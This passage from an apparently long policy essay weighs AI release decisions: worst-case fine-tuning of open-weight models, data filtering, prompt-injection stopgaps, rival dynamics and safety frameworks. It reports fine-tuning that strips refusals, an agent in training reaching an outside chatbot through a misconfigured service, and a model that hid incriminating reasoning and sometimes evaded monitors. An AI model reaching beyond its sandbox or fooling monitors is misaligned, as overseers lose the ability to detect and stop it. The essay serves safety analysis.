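The second baseline was the best open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest at biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after fine-tuning, and the company released it.

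### Advice from outside reviewers

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the tests beforehand. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to do further checks on the protocol test, since an earlier version had overestimated models' performance. The test mattered because o3 had already beaten human experts on the other three biology evaluations.

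OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's published account, and it had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft.

METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much higher the published scores would have had to be to stop the release.

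### What the worst-case tests could miss

The tests give a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, because a more skilled attacker might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data.

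The description of the attacker also left out some realistic cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could download the retrained model without needing the start-up's money or expertise. The tests also used methods from mid-2025, but people can apply later methods to the same weights.

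The method has since spread. In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned its open-weight Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found no new danger compared with existing open models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", because a model can also make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

The reassuring result on hacking was the most likely to become outdated. If general weaknesses were limiting gpt-oss, ordinary progress would remove them in later models, even if no developer tried to improve hacking ability.

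### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data instead of training the model to withhold it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material. The halving made little difference. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way, and the two did about equally well on biology once OpenAI had removed their refusals.

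O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering more thoroughly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to identify harmless documents that the list had flagged and keep them in the data for the last stage of training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no worse on unrelated subjects.

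O'Brien and his colleagues then tried to train the filtered models on the kind of material that had been removed. The filtering still worked after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers had undone earlier defences within several hundred steps. Circuit breakers, which had raised hopes of solving jailbreaks, quickly stopped working after further training on harmless encyclopedia articles.

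That is a large improvement, but on a low standard, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. An attacker may have more trouble finding good material. The text and questions used in this experiment cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

Filtering also did not stop models from answering well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien himself has warned on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

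Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on what they called a medium-sized model. Filtering lowered the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). General abilities did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model already knew little, and they left testing the filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

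Outsiders have little other evidence. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could filter their data but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

Both experiments concerned weapons knowledge, much of which is specific facts found in particular documents. Hacking is probably harder to filter out because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Anthropic warned, when discussing a related technique, that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

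### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare test of this on a leading open-weight model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company built the model by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more training after the initial stage. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in a middle stage of training and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general programming tasks.

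Moonshot then gave the models recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model succeeded if it could run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
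| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot had removed both sources it had identified, so most of the improvement probably came from better general programming ability or from security material that the filter missed.

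The cut looks even smaller next to the pace of progress. Moonshot launched the two models 99 days apart. If the unfiltered score had risen evenly between the launches, the 9.5-point cut would equal about 16 days of progress. This measure is crude because gains get harder near the top of a scale, but it suggests that this kind of filtering delays a rising ability only briefly. An attacker can also make up for the loss by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, six attempts with the released model would solve 96% of tasks, a higher share than three attempts with the unfiltered model would solve.

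These figures come from Moonshot's own test. They cover only the later stages of training, so filtering from the start, as O'Brien's group did, might achieve more.

By the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, the release should be judged by the 90.5% score rather than the 81%, since anyone can now train the model on the material Moonshot left out. The higher score is a first estimate of what a determined attacker would have. DeepSeek's rival open model scored between the two, so K3.1 Pro was behind it as released but would probably be ahead with its skills restored.

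### The argument for ignoring safeguards

The reasoning behind OpenAI's method has five steps.

1. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model and run it unobserved.
2. The developer cannot repair or recall the copies, so a safeguard must survive every attack that people invent while the model is still useful.
3. Attackers can already train refusals away, and no defence in O'Brien's tests withstood a combined attack. The chance that a safeguard lasts, s, is therefore close to zero.
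4. If H₁ is the expected harm while the safeguard works and H₀ is the expected harm without it, the overall expected harm is s × H₁ + (1 − s) × H₀.
5. When s is close to zero, this is almost equal to H₀. The decision then depends on what the model can do without safeguards, weighed against the benefits of releasing it.

Research could overturn only the third step, the forecast. A model that met the standard in Carlini's question about open weights would overturn it.

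### Objections

One objection is that a safeguard can be useful even if it eventually fails, because many people who might misuse a model will not bother to retrain it. This argument is weak for refusals, since one skilled person can remove them and publish the result, and "uncensored" versions of many open models already exist. It is stronger for filtering training data, because somebody must first collect the missing knowledge. A model's size can also deter misuse. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 35 chips, each large enough to hold gpt-oss-120b. But attackers can rent chips, and the most dangerous attackers are the least likely to be deterred.

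Supporters of open models object that the method invites excessive caution. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* notes that people raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. It adds that open models reach a given ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates a shorter lag for hacking, four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

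Developers can give defenders more time by offering a model through their own servers before releasing its weights. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Eleven days is enough time for a preliminary test but too little to patch software worldwide. During that period, British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

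Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was acceptable partly because it was less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. But closed models come with classifiers, monitoring and account bans, so a closed model that could solve 95% of the tasks but blocks nearly all such requests may help attackers less than an open one that solves 81%.

The baseline also rises with every release. Suppose developers publish a model only if it adds no more than three points to the best open model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. If the best score is 40% today and serious danger begins at 70%, ten releases that each add three points will reach the danger level without breaking the rule. The Kimi scores show how much the choice of baseline matters. The released K3.1 Pro scores 47.7 points above K3 but 4.7 points below DeepSeek's model, so it looks like a large step only when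 K3 is the baseline.

Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and advised developers to also consider absolute risk, meaning what a model can do regardless of what else is available. A fixed limit would stop the creep. OpenAI's "High" level is meant to be one, but OpenAI could raise it without outsiders noticing as long as the scores that define it stay private.

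## How a forecast should change a release decision

OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss's refusals of dangerous requests would fail, so it did not have to predict how long they would last. This is one of five ways to respond when a fix may not arrive in time.

- **Wait.** The developer holds the system back until the fix is ready.
- **Release to few people.** Only vetted partners or a small group of testers get access.
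- **Release with fewer abilities.** The developer removes or blocks the abilities that would make a successful attack harmful.
- **Release with monitoring and fast repair.** The developer accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to notice and stop them quickly.
- **Release only if the harm is tolerable with no safeguard.** The developer judges the system as if attackers had already defeated its protections.

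Developers can combine delays, restricted access and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided in early August that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitors that can stop a suspicious task. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, so the other safeguards were still needed. The general release came on September 3, 27 days after the warning.

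### A simple comparison

Suppose a developer has a launch date and a known weakness. Let f be the chance that the fix is ready on that date. If the fix is late, let m be the share of the following year that passes, on average, before it arrives. The developer should then expect to spend this share of the year without the fix:

u = (1 − f) × m.

During that time the developer can wait or use one of the other responses as a stopgap. Compared with waiting, the expected value of a stopgap is

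u × (b − N × s × h) − K.

Here b is the yearly benefit of releasing the system in that form, N is the number of attacks per year, s is the share that succeed, and h is the harm from each successful attack. K is the cost of preparing the stopgap, which the developer pays even if the fix arrives on time. Waiting scores zero because the benefit it gives up is already counted in b. If a delay would also lose customers permanently, b should include that loss.

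The chance of a fix affects only u, so it changes how much a stopgap helps or harms, but not whether it helps or harms. A pessimistic forecast is therefore not enough reason to wait, but it is a reason to prepare a stopgap, because preparing one is worth K only if the developer expects to need it for long enough.

The formula assumes that the developer can add the fix after launch, so it does not apply to open-weight models.

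### A shopping agent

In this example with invented numbers, an agent buys things online for a million users, and prompt injection can hijack it. Each user's agent encounters two planted attacks a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $200. The fix has a 30% chance of being ready at launch and would otherwise take an average of nine more months (0.75 years), so u is 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525.

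| Response until the fix arrives | Benefit per year | Harm per year | Cost to prepare | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to 20,000 users | $0.4m | $0.08m | 0 | $0.2m |
| Let the agent fill a basket but not pay | $14m | $0.4m | 0 | $7.1m |
| Monitor and repair quickly | $20m | $2m | $0.5m | $9.0m |
| Release with no extra safeguard | $20m | $4m | 0 | $8.4m |

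The table assumes that monitoring halves the success rate, and that a hijacked agent that cannot pay does only $20 of harm. Monitoring comes out best, but three inputs could change the choice:

- **Chance of a fix.** If the fix were more than 67% likely to be ready at launch, monitoring would not be worth its preparation cost, and releasing with no extra safeguard would score higher.
- **Harm per success.** If a successful attack on the full agent cost more than about $545, the agent that cannot pay would be the best choice.
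- **Attack volume.** Waiting would win only if attacks were more than 35 times as common.

The last change is less far-fetched than it sounds, because extra attacks cost an attacker almost nothing.

### A model with dangerous biological knowledge

Another example, again with invented numbers, is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It brings $2 billion a year in benefits. Ten groups a year would try to misuse it, and without a safeguard each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. A strong safeguard has a 60% chance of being ready at launch and would otherwise be six months late, so u is 0.2. The table leaves out preparation costs.

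| Response until the safeguard arrives | Benefit per year | Harm per year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to vetted laboratories | $0.3bn | $0.1bn | $0.04bn |
| Send biology questions to a weaker model | $1.6bn | $0.5bn | $0.22bn |
| Monitor and repair quickly | $2bn | $4bn | −$0.4bn |
| Release with no extra safeguard | $2bn | $10bn | −$1.6bn |

Monitoring does badly here because one successful attack before the repair is enough for a catastrophe. Sending biology questions to a weaker model scores best, assuming an attacker who tries to get around this restriction has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. If the chance were 1 in 7,000, releasing only to vetted laboratories would be better. At 1 in 6,000, even waiting would be better than releasing the model with biology questions restricted.

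Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of three. Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures and were off by a factor of about 50 on average, even though they did not have to predict whether an attacker could turn an answer into a weapon.

Releasing the model without an extra safeguard would be worthwhile if each group's chance of success were below 1 in 5,000. That chance depends on how much the model helps, which Anthropic could not establish for Claude Opus 4.

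### What the calculation leaves out

Averaging over outcomes hides whether the harm can be undone. In the biological example, an unprotected release carries about a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, so in 99 years out of 100 nothing would happen and the developer would seem to have been right. Unlike a catastrophe, waiting too long is a mistake the developer can still correct by releasing next month.

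OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, where the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A lab could account for such risks by setting a ceiling on the yearly chance of catastrophe and comparing only the options below it. A ceiling of 1 in 5,000 would exclude the restricted release, which carries a risk of 1 in 2,000, and leave the vetted-laboratories option, which carries a risk of 1 in 10,000.

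The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. People who use a shopping agent have at least chosen to use it, unlike the victims of a pandemic. If a company worth $100 billion released the biological model unprotected and kept the whole $2 billion benefit, its own expected loss would be $1 billion a year, compared with $10 billion for the world, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The company could therefore expect to profit from a release that would be terrible for everyone else.

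The developer usually supplies the estimates too, and outsiders can't easily detect small changes to them. In the shopping example, a manager could remove the case for paying for monitoring by raising the estimated chance of a fix from 60% to 70%. Outside assessors can help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. To assess forecasts as well, these assessors would need the predictions in writing before the results are known.

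### Rivals and marginal risk

A common argument for release is that competitors will soon have equal models, so holding one back prevents little harm. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway. OpenAI has a clause on this in its framework. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it

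- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful competitor, but it could still go almost as low.

The argument is weaker when developers are watching each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release brings a benefit of 30. The first release does 100 in harm, and a second adds only 10 more in harm because attackers already have a similar model. The table shows the total effect on the world.

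| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 0 | −70 |
| **Developer releases** | −70 | −50 |

Releasing improves the total from −70 to −50 if the rival has already released, but lowers it from 0 to −70 if the rival is waiting. Each developer can sincerely justify a release by predicting that the other will release, and if both do, the result is worse than if both had waited. A forecast of what rivals will do therefore has to include how they will react to the developer's own decision.

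Some evidence suggests that developers can slow down without an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic paused new general releases in November. The order of these pauses is consistent with the companies influencing each other, but the companies may just have reacted to the same dangers.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared rules under which developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new level of capability, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground. So they accept that waiting may be right, but doubt that one company can wait alone for long.

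### What use reveals, and who benefits from it

OpenAI's second argument for release is that real use exposes flaws that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it learned, and then restored limited access.

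This is good evidence that labs can learn from use, but the use was internal and limited, so it supports release to a few people much more than release to everyone. A wider release reveals more, including what hostile users will try, but each discovery may then involve harm to someone.

The third argument is that defenders need powerful models to repair software before attackers get similar tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage. If that is right, delay does the most harm in the first months, and a yearly average for b understates that harm.

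Defenders can benefit from a model without a general release. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during an internal test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers before the model was public. Programmes for vetted defenders extend this benefit, but they may miss volunteers who maintain important software and have no security credentials. General release does not fully solve that problem. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work.

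### The case for waiting

Simon Willison and David C have both suggested that, while prompt injection lacks a reliable fix, some products may not be worth releasing.

One reason to wait is that a promised fix can lose urgency after launch. Anthropic's fix for the attack that LayerX reported did not work, yet the browser extension stayed on the market. By contrast, when a US government order took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic had a new classifier in place within three weeks. Two cases don't establish a rule, and OpenAI kept repairing Atlas after launch.

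The formula shows when it matters that launching makes a fix less urgent. In the shopping example, launching with no extra safeguard is worth $8.4 million more than waiting. Launching would have to delay an already late fix by more than three additional years to cancel that advantage. In the biological example, the unprotected model does more harm than good from the start, so launching it is already a bad decision, and any further delay in the fix adds to the harm.

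Supporters of waiting can also point to failed forecasts. Paid forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial examples, and davidad's prediction that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of 2024 was wrong. But Anthropic had its biological safeguards running when it decided it needed them. This record is a good reason to lower f. For the shopping agent, lowering f from 30% to 10% strengthens the case for monitoring but still doesn't make waiting the best choice. For the biological model, a lower f makes a longer wait or a longer restricted release more likely.

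### What written rules require

New legislation increasingly uses companies' own safety frameworks to hold developers to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Most rules require some prediction of capabilities, but they rarely require a prediction of when a safeguard will be ready.

| Rule | What the developer must predict | Lead time | If the safeguard is late |
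|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Whether a model is likely to reach a dangerous level | Safeguard work starts when that looks likely | No release at "High"; development stops at "Critical" until OpenAI has set a standard |
| OpenAI's safety cases | The risk of the next step, argued from evidence | The review comes before the next step | Training stops or the release waits |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Whether a model could reach a dangerous level before its next test | One interval between tests | Google DeepMind may pause release or development |
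| EU Code of Practice | When models will reach the next risk tier | Depends on the developer's estimate | The developer must not proceed while the risk is unacceptable |
| Main US proposals | No forecast of safeguards in published summaries | Varies | The government could block a dangerous model |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires staff to report, before a release, how effective the planned safeguards are and how much risk remains. It doesn't require them to estimate when a missing safeguard will be ready. The blogger ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards "generally don't say anything about level of assurance", which makes the framework a weak commitment.

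In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18, eleven days after warning that Astra might be at that level.

Taken literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold, and many Astra workloads stopped until they met new security rules, but smaller-scale training continued. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on OpenAI's own judgments of when Astra reached the Critical level and when the new standard was complete.

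A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged developers to use them in release decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. The company wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to general release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

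An incident in September shows why such documents need measured results as well as targets. OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. If the alert was top priority, the response was far slower than planned. OpenAI now stops work automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

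Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets a lower alert threshold for each, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. The first version aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training progress. This provides some lead time, but the method doesn't ensure that developers can build a safeguard within it. An alert leads to a response plan, which may include a pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share.

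The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter comes closest to requiring this kind of forecast. Developers who sign it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They also describe the safeguards each tier will need, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well those safeguards work. But they don't have to estimate the chance that the safeguards will be ready by the forecast date.

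Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that it would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner to set up a framework for testing models before deployment.

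In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. This liability would reduce the gap between a company's losses and everyone else's. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, about 20 times as long as the period between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the release.

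A requirement for approval also needs people to run the tests. Discussing an earlier policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that a pre-release check would bind developers only in proportion to the government's testing capacity. If testers fall behind, either safe models are delayed too or the check becomes a formality.

### Putting checkpoints into capability plans

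A developer can allow for delays in finishing a safeguard when it plans a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its models have a 10% chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability by the end of October, and that a team has a 90% chance of finishing the safeguard within nine months. If the team starts by the end of January, there is at least an 80% chance that the safeguard will be ready before the models reach that level. If the team starts only when a test detects the dangerous ability, the developer may have to delay the release by nine months. Managers under commercial pressure would then have to decide whether to keep delaying it.

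The same plan can include a forecast at each point where stopping is still fairly cheap.

| Decision | Forecast to record | If the chance is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Will the safeguard pass its test before the model becomes dangerous? | Shrink or postpone the run |
| Allow staff to use the model | Will monitors stop an unauthorised action within the target time? | Keep the model in its sealed environment |
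| Release the model generally | Will the safeguard withstand six months of adaptive attacks? | Use the stopgap chosen in advance |

The developer should choose the required probabilities and the stopgaps before the answers are known, preferably with forecasters whose pay does not depend on the launch. It also has to set aside resources for the stopgap in advance. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, for example, takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If a plan does not reserve that computing power, monitoring will not be available when the fix is late.

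Each new model also needs its own forecast, because a safeguard can become less effective as capabilities grow. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A forecast based on how well monitoring had worked on the previous model would have been too optimistic.
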